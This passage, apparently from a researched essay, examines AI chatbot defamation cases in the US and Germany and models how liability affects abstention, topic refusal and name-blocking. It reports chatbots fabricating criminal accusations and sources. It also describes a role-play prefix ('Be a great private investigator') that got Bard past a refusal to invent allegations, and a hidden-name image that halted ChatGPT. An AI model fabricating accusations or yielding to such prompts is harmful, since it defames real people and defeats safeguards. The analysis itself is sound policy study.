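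On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware court must accept the plaintiff's allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win, a more lenient standard than the one in federal courts. Adams did not have the letters and did not know which falsehoods they listed. But they might have described the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, and those people might have done nothing. If so, Starbuck might be able to prove actual malice. She applied the same reasoning to his allegation that the chatbot had admitted to a deliberate bias against him.

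The ruling is therefore very weak evidence of whether Google will eventually pay. Starbuck will have to prove that particular people acted with actual malice, because in American defamation law a company's state of mind is that of the individuals responsible for the publication. Adams conceded that there is hardly any case law on who those individuals are when a model wrote the words, but she left open the possibility that they include the lawyers who received Starbuck's letters.

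Damages were a smaller obstacle for Starbuck than for Walters. Starbuck described his fear that the accusations might lead someone to attack him or his family. Adams held that this distress was enough for now, even under the stricter of the two state laws that might apply.

Keene's case depends on complaints too. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a post on a small blog that follows AI litigation, says that he must also prove actual malice. He alleges that he complained three times in 2025, that Google privately apologized, and that false overviews continued to appear until late September 2026. The early falsehoods mostly concerned a life sentence, but two of the later ones called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". No court has decided whether a complaint about one false statement puts a company on notice of a different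 one later, which matters a great deal when a model invents something different each time.

Volokh has argued since 2023 that a company should be liable even under the actual malice standard if it learns that its software keeps producing a specific falsehood and doesn't promptly take reasonable steps to stop it. Benesch advises plaintiffs to look for the same pattern of repeated errors, prior notice and failure to correct them. If courts agree, the legal penalty for a false statement about a public figure will be close to zero until that person complains and may then become large. A company would then have a strong reason to fix the falsehoods that people report, but much less reason to make the model say "I don't know" in place of falsehoods that nobody has found yet.

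Private individuals such as Okafor usually need to prove only negligence, so an AI company could be liable for its first false statement about them even if no one had complained. But none of these decisions has held an AI company negligent, and Walters also failed to prove negligence.

### Google's own words in Germany

German courts have been less forgiving. In January 2026, two Munich publishers found that searching for their names with the German word for a fraud scheme produced an AI Overview linking them to scams and subscription traps. One source it cited was a law firm's warning notice, which the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) says concerned a different company. According to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*, the publishers sent Google a formal notice on February 2, and the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction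 on May 28 (case 26 O 869/26).

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. Search results point to what other people have written, but Google's system had rewritten the material in its own structure and drawn a connection that none of the linked pages made. Google replied that users could check the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that a speaker is normally responsible for a statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. The trade magazine Security Management reports that the court also found that an algorithm's output has no free-speech protection. In the United States, by contrast, the actual malice rule that Google relies on against Starbuck comes from the constitutional protection of speech.

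On September 24, 2026, a court in Aachen adopted the Munich reasoning in a case about a doctor. When users asked why he had left his post as chief physician, Google's AI Mode answered with a serious criminal allegation. There had been real proceedings, but they concerned another former university professor. The doctor explained the mistake to Google in late August, and Google said in mid-September that it would take no action. The court then ordered Google to stop making the allegation, without hearing its side first. Google can still challenge the order.

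These rulings do not settle German law. Search Engine Journal describes a June 2026 Berlin decision that treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results, not as Google's own speech. That decision may be compatible with these rulings, because the case concerned trademarks and the overview had accurately repeated what other sites said. A higher court might have clarified the law, but Google reportedly settled the Munich case after announcing an appeal.

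The German courts can fine Google up to €250,000 each time it violates an injunction. Unlike damages, these fines apply only if Google repeats a false statement, so the first one costs it only the legal expenses. The injunctions came quickly, about four months after the first notice in Munich and about one month after it in Aachen. But each injunction covers particular statements about particular people, so Google can comply by suppressing those statements without changing how its model handles uncertainty about anyone else.

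### Whether a confident falsehood costs more

A model's confidence is not an element of defamation. If two chatbots accuse Okafor in identical words, one with 95% confidence and the other with 40%, the statements are equally false and harmful to her. Courts do consider how confident the words sound, because that affects whether an ordinary reader would take them as fact.

A flat assertion is the riskiest kind of false statement for the company. The Munich court mentioned that the overview opened with "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices" and went on to list warning signs and tips. Apparent evidence adds to the risk. In Keene's case, Judge Thomas Durkin reasoned that a factual statement with a citation suggests to readers that they don't need to look further. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot invented its sources, and Adams noted that courts have accepted fabrication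 as evidence of actual malice.

None of these decisions concerns an accusation that includes its own hedge, such as "She was probably convicted, but I'm only 60% sure." *Walters* comes closest, since ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't do what he asked, and the case gives some reason to think a specific expression of doubt would help the company. But a parent who reads that the school treasurer was probably convicted of embezzlement will still think less of her, and the hedge may protect the company little better than "in my opinion" would. The law therefore gives a company more reason to make its model abstain than to make it state its confidence accurately, even though some users would learn more from an accurate statement of confidence.

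Courts have reacted to general disclaimers in different ways.

| Decision | Stage | What the company relied on | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters (Georgia, May 2025) | After both sides gathered evidence | Repeated warnings to an experienced user | Helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault |
| Munich publishers (May 2026) | Temporary injunction | Links to sources, and users' general distrust of AI | No excuse |
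| Starbuck (Delaware, July 2026) | Motion to dismiss | Warnings that the complaint didn't mention | Left until there is evidence |
| Keene (Illinois, September 2026) | Motion to dismiss | A warning that overviews "may include mistakes", and links | Warning left until later; links no excuse |

Some of this disagreement is a matter of timing. Adams and Durkin did not yet have evidence of what warnings users had seen, and both could still side with Google once they do. Keene's lawyer says that his own test searches showed no warnings. But Durkin also gave a reason for treating search differently. Riehl had deliberately asked an AI system to produce a piece of work, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact and has no particular reason to doubt the answer. If other courts accept this distinction, a disclaimer will protect a chatbot better than a search summary.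 Inforrm raises the possibility that this protection will weaken as people come to rely on chatbots for ordinary facts.

The disagreement affects how much abstention the law encourages. Suppose the risk of lawsuits is equivalent to losing 3 points for each false accusation, so that answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. If a disclaimer defeats two-thirds of the claims, the penalty falls to 1 point and the threshold to 50%. A one-line disclaimer would then let the company's model make accusations that it would otherwise have withheld. In Munich, such a disclaimer seems to have given Google no protection.

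### How a lawsuit differs from a lost point

Legal liability resembles a grading penalty in that neither punishes a lucky guess. If a chatbot is only 30% confident that someone has a conviction, but states it as fact and happens to be right, that person has no defamation claim. A test would also give the answer full marks. Both systems can discourage reckless guessing only by penalizing the guesses that turn out wrong.

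But a grading penalty applies to every wrong answer, and defamation law to only some of them. This matters most for yes-or-no questions about wrongdoing, where a false "yes" may lead to a lawsuit and a false "no" almost certainly won't. Suppose again that a correct answer is worth 1 point to the company, that "I don't know" is worth nothing, and that a false accusation costs 3 points. A false denial costs nothing. If the model's confidence that Okafor has a conviction is p, then:

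"yes" earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, "no" earns 1 − p, and "I don't know" earns 0.

Unless the model is certain of her guilt, 1 − p is above zero, so "no" beats "I don't know". "Yes" beats "no" only when p is above 80%. The table compares the best reply under this rule with that in a test that deducts 3 points for any error.

| Confidence that she has a conviction | Test that penalizes every error | Cost for false accusations only |
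|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | "No" | "No" |
| 25% to 75% | "I don't know" | "No" |
| 75% to 80% | "Yes" | "No" |
| Above 80% | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Under the legal rule, the model never abstains. If it is 70% confident that Okafor has a conviction, it should still tell the school board that he has none, although it will be wrong in seven such cases out of ten. The calculation leaves out that customers may leave if they learn that a chatbot cleared an embezzler, and that the school might try to sue on other grounds. Still, defamation law on its own rewards a model for clearing people's names rather than for admitting ignorance.

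Lawsuits are also rarer and slower feedback than tests, which deduct points for every error within seconds. Walters waited almost two years for a decision. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that the parties in *Wolf River Electric v. Google* were still disputing whether the case belonged in state or federal court. By the time a judge rules, the company may have replaced the model. Starbuck first complained about Bard, which Google has since merged into Gemini, and the two sides now disagree about how much those early complaints matter.

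Another difference is that a model loses its 3 points no matter how hard its developer tried to prevent the error. Under the reasoning in *Walters*, a company that takes enough care pays nothing for the errors that remain, so further improvement saves it no money in court. A standard of care that specifically required abstention could give companies a reason to train for it, but Cason's decision did not set one.

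Finally, a developer can use a grading penalty directly as a training reward, as Mohamadi and colleagues did with logic puzzles. A court order or damages award instead goes to the company, whose employees must decide how to respond. If they want the model to abstain more carefully, they need thousands of questions about real people, with reliable answers, to train and test it on. Terven and colleagues used 8,000 marked answers for their trivia selector, whereas Starbuck's lawsuit supplies only 22 false statements, all about one man. Those are very few to train a model on, but enough to write a list of forbidden phrases or a filter on his name.

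## When refusing a whole topic is cheaper than abstaining claim by claim

Filtering one person's name costs a company almost nothing. Teaching a model to judge how likely each accusation is to be true takes research, training data and computing. Whether that training pays off depends on how much a false accusation is likely to cost the company and how much a correct answer earns. A small economic model shows how these quantities interact. Its dollar figures, probabilities and question counts are invented unless the text names a source.

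### The effective legal penalty

Let q be the chance that a false accusation ends in a claim the company has to pay, D the cost of such a claim, including lawyers' fees, and v the company's gain from a correct answer. If the chatbot's confidence in an accusation is p, making the accusation earns the company on average

p × v − (1 − p) × q × D,

and abstaining earns nothing. Dividing by v gives the scoring rule of a test that awards 1 point for a correct answer and deducts L points for an error, where

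L = qD/v.

The effective legal penalty, L, is the expected legal cost of one false statement, measured in units of the value of one correct answer. The confidence threshold for answering is L/(1 + L), as in a test that penalizes wrong answers.

Suppose that a claim costs $500,000 and a correct answer earns one cent. (A subscriber who pays $20 a month and asks 500 questions brings in four cents per question, and most of that might go on computing and other costs.)

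| Chance that a false accusation leads to a paid claim (q) | Expected cost of a false accusation | Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | half a cent | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 million | 5 cents | 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 cents | 50 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 | 5,000 | 99.98% |

One answer earns so little that even very rare legal claims affect whether it is worth giving. If one false accusation in 100 million leads to a paid claim, the company gains by letting its chatbot make an accusation that is only 40% likely to be true. If one in a million does, the company does better if the chatbot withholds even an accusation that is 97% likely to be true. In the earlier illustration of liability as a price, an invented conviction had an expected cost of $20, which would make the penalty 2,000 and the confidence threshold 99.95%.

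One company may face different penalties for different products, because q is probably higher for search summaries, which victims are more likely to see, than for private chats. The gain from a correct answer matters just as much. At a q of one in a million, a background-check service that earns a dollar per answer would face a penalty of only 0.5, compared with 50 for the chatbot. A cheap general-purpose chatbot therefore has more reason to avoid the subject than a specialist service does, unless the specialist's errors lead to many more legal claims.

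### One name after a complaint

When Okafor complains about an invented conviction, q rises sharply, but only for her, because the company can no longer say it was unaware of the falsehood and she will be watching for it to reappear. If q rises to 1 in 10,000, the chatbot should accuse her of something only if it is more than 99.98% confident.

The company would have great difficulty showing that its model meets this standard. When a test of n answers finds no errors, the tester can be 95% sure only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 5,000 would take roughly 15,000 answers about Okafor without one false accusation, and the company might have to repeat the test every time it updated the model.

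Blocking a name requires no estimate of confidence. The company loses a cent for each useful reply it blocks and saves $50 for each false accusation, so the block pays if more than about one reply in 5,000 would contain a false accusation. If users ask about Okafor 1,000 times a year, blocking her name costs the company at most $10 a year, including lost replies about her roses and about other people called Dana Okafor. One false accusation would cost it five times as much on average.

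The same ratio of one in 5,000 applies to a celebrity, but the company has more reason to pay for an alternative to blocking the name. If users ask about someone ten million times a year, the replies earn up to $100,000, so the company could afford to spend $20,000 on a correction that preserved most of them. It would not spend that much to preserve $10 worth of replies about Okafor. On this calculation, companies will mostly block the names of people few users ask about, and will look for an alternative when a famous person complains.

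### Three policies for a thousand accusations

Most people have never complained, so the company also needs a policy for them. Suppose q is about 1 in 5.6 million, which makes L equal to 9. Users ask 1,000 questions to which the model's best answer is an accusation against a named person. The model is 95% confident in 600 of these answers, 60% confident in 300 and 20% confident in 100, and it is perfectly calibrated. For now, the chatbot can only make the accusation or decline to answer.

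| Policy | True accusations | False accusations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 770 | 230 | 770 − 9 × 230 = −1,300 |
| Answer only the 600 | 570 | 30 | 570 − 9 × 30 = 300 |
| Refuse the whole topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abstaining on the 400 doubtful answers is the best policy here. But if the model is overconfident and only 85% of the other 600 answers are right, the chatbot makes 510 true accusations and 90 false ones. That scores −300, so the company does better to refuse the whole topic. The break-even accuracy is 90%, the same as the threshold.

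Refusal has another advantage, because the company doesn't need to find out which answers are reliable. Let K be the cost of building reliable confidence estimates, measured in correct answers like the other scores. If the chatbot answers n questions with accuracy a, it earns na − n(1 − a)L, so abstention beats topic-level refusal when

n[(1 + L)a − L] > K.

In the well-calibrated example, the left side is 300 points, or $3 for every 1,000 questions. A $1 million project to improve the model's confidence estimates would pay for itself only after about 330 million questions about accusations. The largest chatbots might receive that many, but a small company building on someone else's model probably won't.

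Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) applies the economics of accidents to chatbots. That field distinguishes taking precautions from doing less of the risky activity. Abstaining claim by claim is a precaution, since the chatbot still discusses a topic such as crime but takes more care over each claim. Refusing the whole topic reduces the activity, which saves the company the cost of the precaution, but users lose the true answers as well as the false ones.

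Part of K grows with the number of questions. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 testing four leading models, or roughly three cents per question for each model. That covered two answers, a comparison between them and the grading. If the second answer and the comparison made up half the cost, checking all 1,000 accusations would cost about $16, five times what the company gains from abstention in the example. A company could spend much less, since the models in the experiment reasoned at length and a developer can run its own models for less than it charges others.

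In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) raise the same difficulty about systems that repeatedly revise an answer before showing it. They quote OpenAI's chief executive as saying that an early version of ChatGPT cost a few cents per chat, and cite estimates that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of the exchange. Users also have to wait while the model checks its answer.

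Even a free safeguard might not raise accuracy enough to justify answering. On SimpleQA's obscure questions, the best of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested with the safeguard was right about 87% of the time when it answered. If accusations against little-known people are as difficult as those questions, a company with a penalty of 9 should refuse the topic.

### Too small or too large a penalty

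A larger legal penalty doesn't always give the company more reason to improve its model's confidence estimates. Without these estimates, the company can only answer every question or refuse them all. The estimates' value is the score from answering selectively minus the higher of the scores from those two options. The table gives this value for the same 1,000 questions, assuming perfect calibration.

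| Penalty (L) | Answer everything | Answer selectively | Refuse everything | Value of confidence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 770 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 540 | 600 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 480 | 0 | 400 |
| 9 | −1,300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 19 | −3,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −10,730 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If errors carry no penalty, the company answers everything and has no use for the estimates. At a penalty of 1, it withholds only the 100 worst answers. The estimates add the most, about 470 points, when the penalty is around 3.3. At a penalty of 19, the threshold reaches 95%, so even the model's best answers no longer earn any points and the company may as well refuse the topic.

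A penalty of 1 corresponds to one paid claim per 50 million false accusations, and a penalty of 19 to one per 2.6 million. Nearly all the company's incentive to improve calibration lies in that range. More frequent lawsuits would protect more people from false accusations but would also remove the company's reason to work out which accusations are true.

The upper end of the range depends on how much information the model has. If it could search court records and get 99% of its best answers right, refusing the whole topic would be better only if the penalty exceeded 99. Investing in better information can therefore still be worthwhile when penalties are too high for better calibration alone to help.

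### Benefits that the company doesn't collect

So far, the scores leave out the benefit to users, such as a school board that learns of a treasurer's real conviction. Suppose a correct answer is worth 4 points to society as a whole, including the company's 1 point, and a false accusation does 9 points of harm, all of which the company has to pay for. Then:

company's threshold = 9/(1 + 9) = 90%

society's threshold = 9/(4 + 9) = 69%

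When the model's confidence is between 69% and 90%, the company gains by withholding an answer that would do more good than harm on average. Suppose again that 85% of the 600 best answers are right. The company would lose 300 points by giving them, so it refuses the topic, even though they would be worth 510 × 4 − 90 × 9 = 1,230 points to society. Answering everything wouldn't be best for society either, because the 300 answers with 60% confidence would do 360 points more harm than good.

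The two thresholds would be equal if the company paid for only a quarter of the harm. It would then lose 2.25 points per error, so its threshold would be 2.25/(1 + 2.25), or 69%. In general, the share of the harm the company pays for should equal the share of the benefit it collects. If most people never learn what a chatbot says about them in private conversations, the company may already pay for much less than a quarter of the harm. Its chatbot would then make too many accusations rather than too few.

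### The economics of chilled speech

In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court warned of self-censorship, which lawyers call a "chilling effect". The Court had already created the actual malice rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) because of the same fear.

Bar-Gill and Hamdani (2002), in *Optimal Liability for Libel*, explain why this fear makes economic sense. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt official can't stop its competitors from repeating the story, and its subscription price doesn't reflect all the corruption the story deters. If it collects only part of the benefit of its true stories but pays for all the harm of its false ones, it will publish too little. A chatbot company that refuses to discuss crimes has the same reason to be overcautious.

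But Bar-Gill and Hamdani argue that the Court considered only the decision to publish. A newspaper also has to decide how much to spend checking a story, and reducing its liability may make it check too little. In their example, a source whose tips are right 70% of the time says that a politician is having an affair. A $10,000 investigation has a 60% chance of establishing the truth, and a $20,000 investigation has an 80% chance. If the investigation fails, the investigator's report is no more reliable than the original tip.

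The newspaper has a 70% chance of publishing the story with either investigation. The more expensive one costs $10,000 more, but it raises the chance of publishing a true story from 61.6% to 65.8% and lowers the chance of publishing a false one from 8.4% to 4.2%. Both changes are 4.2 percentage points, and $10,000 divided by 4.2% is about $238,095. Society should therefore prefer the more expensive investigation if a true story is worth more than that amount. But because the newspaper publishes equally often either way, it will pay for the more expensive investigation only if a false story would cost it more than $238,095 in damages.

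Bar-Gill and Hamdani prove that no single level of damages leads to the best decisions about both checking and publishing. Where checking is worthwhile, they propose setting damages equal to the social benefit of a true story, even if the harm differs. Where it isn't, they propose low damages if publication is likely to do more good than harm, and high damages otherwise. They acknowledge that these results don't translate directly into legal rules, and a court would struggle to put a value on the truth about a politician's affair.

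A chatbot company also decides both how much to spend on confidence estimates and which accusations to allow. In the example with 1,000 questions and perfect calibration, the estimates are worth 1,000 points to society, because answering selectively scores 2,010 and answering everything scores 1,010. They are worth at most about 470 points to the company, whatever the penalty. Changing the penalty can therefore bring the company's threshold closer to society's, but it can't make the company value calibration as much as society does.

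It is less clear that the proposed damages would work for chatbots. In the newspaper example, checking changes which stories appear but not how many, and the newspaper's savings match society's gains. A chatbot that learns to abstain makes fewer accusations, so its savings no longer match society's gains.

Platforms that host other people's posts face a related choice. Some scholars worry that liability makes them remove too much, and others that immunity makes them remove too little. The Laboratorium (2023), a law blog, models a platform that doesn't know which posts are harmful and has to pay to investigate them. A platform that deletes every post on a risky subject saves that cost, just as a chatbot company does when it refuses a topic.

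Liability might sometimes encourage speech instead. In *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, Hemel and Porat (2019) describe a "warming effect", in which liability makes statements more credible and may increase the quality and quantity of speech. For a chatbot company, greater trust could raise the value of a correct answer. If that value rose from one cent to two, the penalty for a false answer would fall from 9 times the value to 4.5 times, and the accuracy needed to justify answering would fall from 90% to 82%. The 600 answers with 85% accuracy would then be worth giving. But users must know about the liability and trust the chatbot more because of it. Many people already trust AI advice too much, so the effect may be small.

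*Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* also finds that strict defamation law deters true criticism, lax law fails to deter frivolous accusations, and moderate law is often the best choice. The result depends largely on how well courts can separate true accusations from false ones. This matters here too, because if courts often find against true accusations, answering carries a high risk of liability even when the model is perfectly informed.

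### An easier way to avoid accusations

Instead of abstaining or refusing, the company could build a system that says only positive things about people, which Henderson and colleagues warn liability may encourage. In 2023, such a system was technically much easier to build than an accurate one. Existing programs could tell positive from negative text with over 97% accuracy on a popular benchmark, while reliable calibration at scale was still unsolved.

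The same warning applies in the model when the chatbot can deny accusations. Suppose all 1,000 questions are yes-or-no, a correct denial scores 1 point, and a false denial scores 0 because nobody sues over it. If only 85% of the 600 best answers are right, denying every accusation scores 290, one point for each correct denial. That beats refusing the topic, which scores 0, and answering selectively, which scores −300 if the chatbot abstains on the other 400 questions and −100 if it denies those accusations.

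For users, blanket denial is much worse than refusal. After a refusal, a school board can still look for the court records, but a false denial may lead it to stop looking. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a system that conceals true information about a sexual predator. Here too, the calculation omits customers who might leave if they discovered the false denials.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

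The company rarely knows exactly how accurate its model's answers are. Suppose it considers 85% and 95% equally likely for the 600 best answers. Answering them would score either −300 or 300, for an average of zero, so refusing is better if building confidence estimates costs anything. A test on a few hundred accusations with known answers would usually show which figure was right. But good results on one set of questions may not carry over to another, as Terven and colleagues found when they applied their selector to new trivia questions. According to Henderson and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback also tends to worsen a model's calibration, even when it makes the model safer in other ways.

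The company knows even less about q. Courts have decided few cases, and nobody can count the false accusations that never came to light. Suppose the company thinks the rate is equally likely to be one paid claim per 100 million false accusations or one per million. The average is about one per 2 million, nearly all of it from the higher rate, which is a hundred times the lower one. That average gives a penalty of 25 and a threshold of 96%, so the company should refuse the topic even if its best answers are 95% accurate. If it knew that the lower rate was correct, it should answer most of the questions.

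The penalty also leaves out the legal costs of true accusations. Someone with a real conviction may sue anyway, and the company has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. If one true accusation in ten million leads to a baseless suit that costs $100,000 to defend, each true accusation costs the company one cent on average, which cancels the gain from giving it. The company should then refuse the whole topic, even if every answer is certain to be correct. *The Economics of Libel Litigation* reports that litigation costs affect how much information the media produce far more than damage awards do. If the same is true of AI companies, cheaper and faster dismissal of baseless suits might preserve more true answers than lower damages would.

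So far we have assumed that the company cares only about average gains and losses. That seems reasonable for a large AI company, which could afford a single $500,000 claim. But one flaw in a model could produce false accusations against thousands of people at once, and a smaller company might not survive the resulting lawsuits. If the company counts legal costs double to allow for this risk, a penalty of 9 becomes 18. The 600 answers with 95% accuracy then score 30 points instead of 300, which may not cover the cost of identifying them.

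If the company's insurance premium doesn't depend on how its chatbot behaves, the insurer pays for extra false accusations and the company has little reason to withhold any. Adjusting the premium to the risk would give the company a reason to be careful again. But an insurer can check whether a chatbot refuses to discuss crimes much more easily than whether it is well calibrated, so it might offer a discount for refusal. Sarel similarly argues that under EU proposals that tied liability to regulatory duties, companies might do more than the rules require just to avoid being liable.

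A topic-level refusal may also let some accusations through. Henderson and colleagues asked Google's Bard what Peter Henderson had been accused of, and it declined to answer. When they began the request with "Be a great private investigator", it invented detailed allegations of academic misconduct and quotations from him. If 1% of the 1,000 questions got past the refusal, the company would lose about 13 points on average, which hardly affects the comparison. For someone who has already complained, a single failure costs $50 on average, so the company has a strong reason to add a filter that checks the output for that person's name.

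Finally, users may dislike refusals enough to affect the company's choice. Suppose the company loses c points for each unanswered question. Refusing the topic leaves 1,000 questions unanswered, while answering the 600 leaves 400. Even if just 85% of those answers are right, giving them is better than refusing the topic if c is above 0.5, half the value of a correct answer. In the user study of chatbots that sometimes abstain, satisfaction fell only slightly, so annoyance alone probably won't stop a company from refusing a subject that few of its customers ask about.

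## What AI companies have done when people complained or sued

When someone complains about a false accusation, AI companies have tended to suppress that person's name rather than refuse a whole subject. OpenAI and Meta have blocked names, and Google withdrew a model from one of its websites. None of the three announced in response that it had trained a model to abstain more carefully. But outsiders usually can't see changes in training the way they can see a block, so companies may rely on blocks less than the public record suggests.

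### Six names that ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It would start to answer a question about him, then delete the text and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024). Users soon found five more names that had the same effect.

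According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the error appeared even when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That request doesn't contain the name, so the model's reply must have triggered the block. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) likewise attributes the error to a hard-coded filter that checks the output before the user sees it.

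The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses use its models. The models could still write all six names, and OpenAI had only stopped its consumer chatbot from showing them. This filter would not have stopped another company's chatbot built on the API from repeating the same accusations.

| Name | Who he is | Known complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened in 2023 to sue for defamation |
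| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had defamed him, but didn't sue |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection lawyer | Apparently asked OpenAI to erase his data |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None; he says he made no request |
| David Faber | American television journalist | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear which David Mayer | None known; OpenAI called the block a mistake |

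Hood's case is the best evidence that a legal threat led to a block. ChatGPT had said that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the error. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* recalls that a reader noticed the block on his name about a month after the threat. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ars Technica says that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, while Binns and Edwards say that Hood apparently dropped his suit in February 2024. Either way, the block also removed true statements, so ChatGPT could no longer tell users that he was the whistleblower.

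Turley's case is less clear. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, citing a Washington Post article that didn't exist. He told 404 Media that OpenAI never contacted him. In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024), he complained that the program had falsely accused academics and then "effectively erased" them.

Suing OpenAI didn't guarantee a block. The radio host Mark Walters had already sued when Ars Technica tested ChatGPT, and it still wrote his name. Turley's name was blocked although he hadn't sued. Reporters also tested the theory that OpenAI had blocked people whose work appears in The New York Times' copyright suit against it. Zittrain and Turley both fit that description, but the names of other authors cited in the suit caused no errors. Techdirt criticizes Ars Technica for claiming to know the reason for the blocks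 when the evidence was mostly circumstantial, but suggests that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats, as the calculation for Okafor's name also implied.

The block on David Mayer affected everyone with that name. A teacher with a student called David Mayer, for example, couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The block may have been meant for a theater professor in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the professor's name as an alias, and the professor's family said the confusion had disrupted his travel, bank transactions and academic letters. If OpenAI blocked the name for his sake, it repeated the watch list's mistake of treating a name as belonging to one person. OpenAI would not say whether his history had anything to do with the block.

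Blocking a name also gives strangers a way to disrupt the chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside an image of a math problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user might not have understood why. A website owner could perhaps use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

OpenAI removed the Mayer block in early December 2024 and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The names of Turley, Faber, Zittrain and Hood still caused errors when The New York Times reported on them that month.

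### Meta's attempts to fix one man's record

Before he sued Google, the activist Robby Starbuck had a similar dispute with Meta. Its chatbot, Meta AI, said he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, when he was at home in Tennessee. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta* (Starbuck, 2025), describes in detail what Meta did next. It gives only his side, and the case settled before a court could test his account.

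| Date | Event, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| August 5, 2024 | Starbuck discovers the claims, and his lawyer writes to Meta the same day |
| August 23, 2024 | Meta's lawyer says that it has made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate replies about him, and considers the matter closed |
| By December 4, 2024 | Meta AI tells a relative and a colleague that he was at the riot |
| April 11, 2025 | Meta AI's website responds to questions about him with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now" |
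| April 21, 2025 | Meta AI's voice feature tells a colleague that he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor |
| April 29, 2025 | Starbuck sues |

Meta seems to have tried a correction first and used a block only after that failed. It is unclear from the complaint what the enhancements were. They may have included training, a new instruction to the model or something else.

The block was incomplete. In April 2025, Starbuck asked Meta AI who got the credit for changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. It gave his name and, in its next reply, linked him to the riot. Meta's filter apparently checked the user's question rather than the model's answer, since Meta AI could still write his name. The filter also didn't cover the voice feature. In Starbuck's own test, that feature added that he had promoted Holocaust denial and that the authorities should consider removing his parental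 rights.

Starbuck also objected to the block, because users might wonder what he had done to get banned from the chatbot. He had wanted Meta to correct the false statements without permanently removing him from discussion on its platforms.

ChatGPT and Grok handled the accusation better. According to the complaint, both searched the web and found no evidence that Starbuck had been at the Capitol. ChatGPT, whose sources included a database of more than 1,500 federal defendants, identified Meta AI as the only source of the claim. This helps a user more than abstention or a block because it corrects the falsehood. But it was probably easier because Starbuck had publicized the mistake. If a chatbot invented a conviction for Okafor, a search would be unlikely to find an article that denied it. Starbuck disputes a claim by Meta's lawyer that other AI tools gave similar false replies in August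 2024.

After the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, apologized and conceded that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem" (The Hill, *Meta executive apologizes after conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues over AI chatbot*). The law professor James Grimmelmann told Fortune that preventing such hallucinations is "an honestly difficult problem".

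Sometimes a company's first response is to deny responsibility. Four days after Starbuck's letter, Facebook's support service replied that Meta didn't see how it could be responsible for the content, and suggested that he contact whoever had posted it. Microsoft faced criticism in 2024 after its chatbot Copilot called the reporter Martin Bernklau a child abuser. Binns and Edwards cite an article on the case with a headline accusing Microsoft of trying to "launder responsibility".

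### Google withdraws Gemma from a website

On October 30, 2025, Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a model that developers can download and run themselves (Blackburn, 2025). When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma falsely described a relationship with a state trooper that involved "non-consensual acts". It dated this to a 1987 election campaign, although she ran in 1998, and provided links that led to error pages and unrelated articles.

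Blackburn's name is presumably familiar to Gemma, so a model that abstained only on unfamiliar names would have answered this question too. She asked Google to explain the error, remove the defamatory material and prevent similar statements. Google could in principle have met the last demand by training Gemma to abstain when it had no evidence for an accusation. But she also told Google to "shut it down until you can control it", which would prevent false accusations by preventing all answers.

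The next day, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. According to VentureBeat, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Gemma remained available through the API, and copies that developers had already downloaded were unaffected. Blackburn said more than 200 million people had downloaded the model.

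The timing strongly suggests that Senator Blackburn's letter prompted the withdrawal, although Android Authority reports that Google's statement did not directly address the letter. The withdrawal is much weaker evidence that defamation law influenced Google. Blackburn had questioned a Google executive at a Senate hearing the day before she wrote, and Google might reasonably worry more about what a senator could do to its business than about damages. An ordinary person with the same complaint would probably have had less effect.

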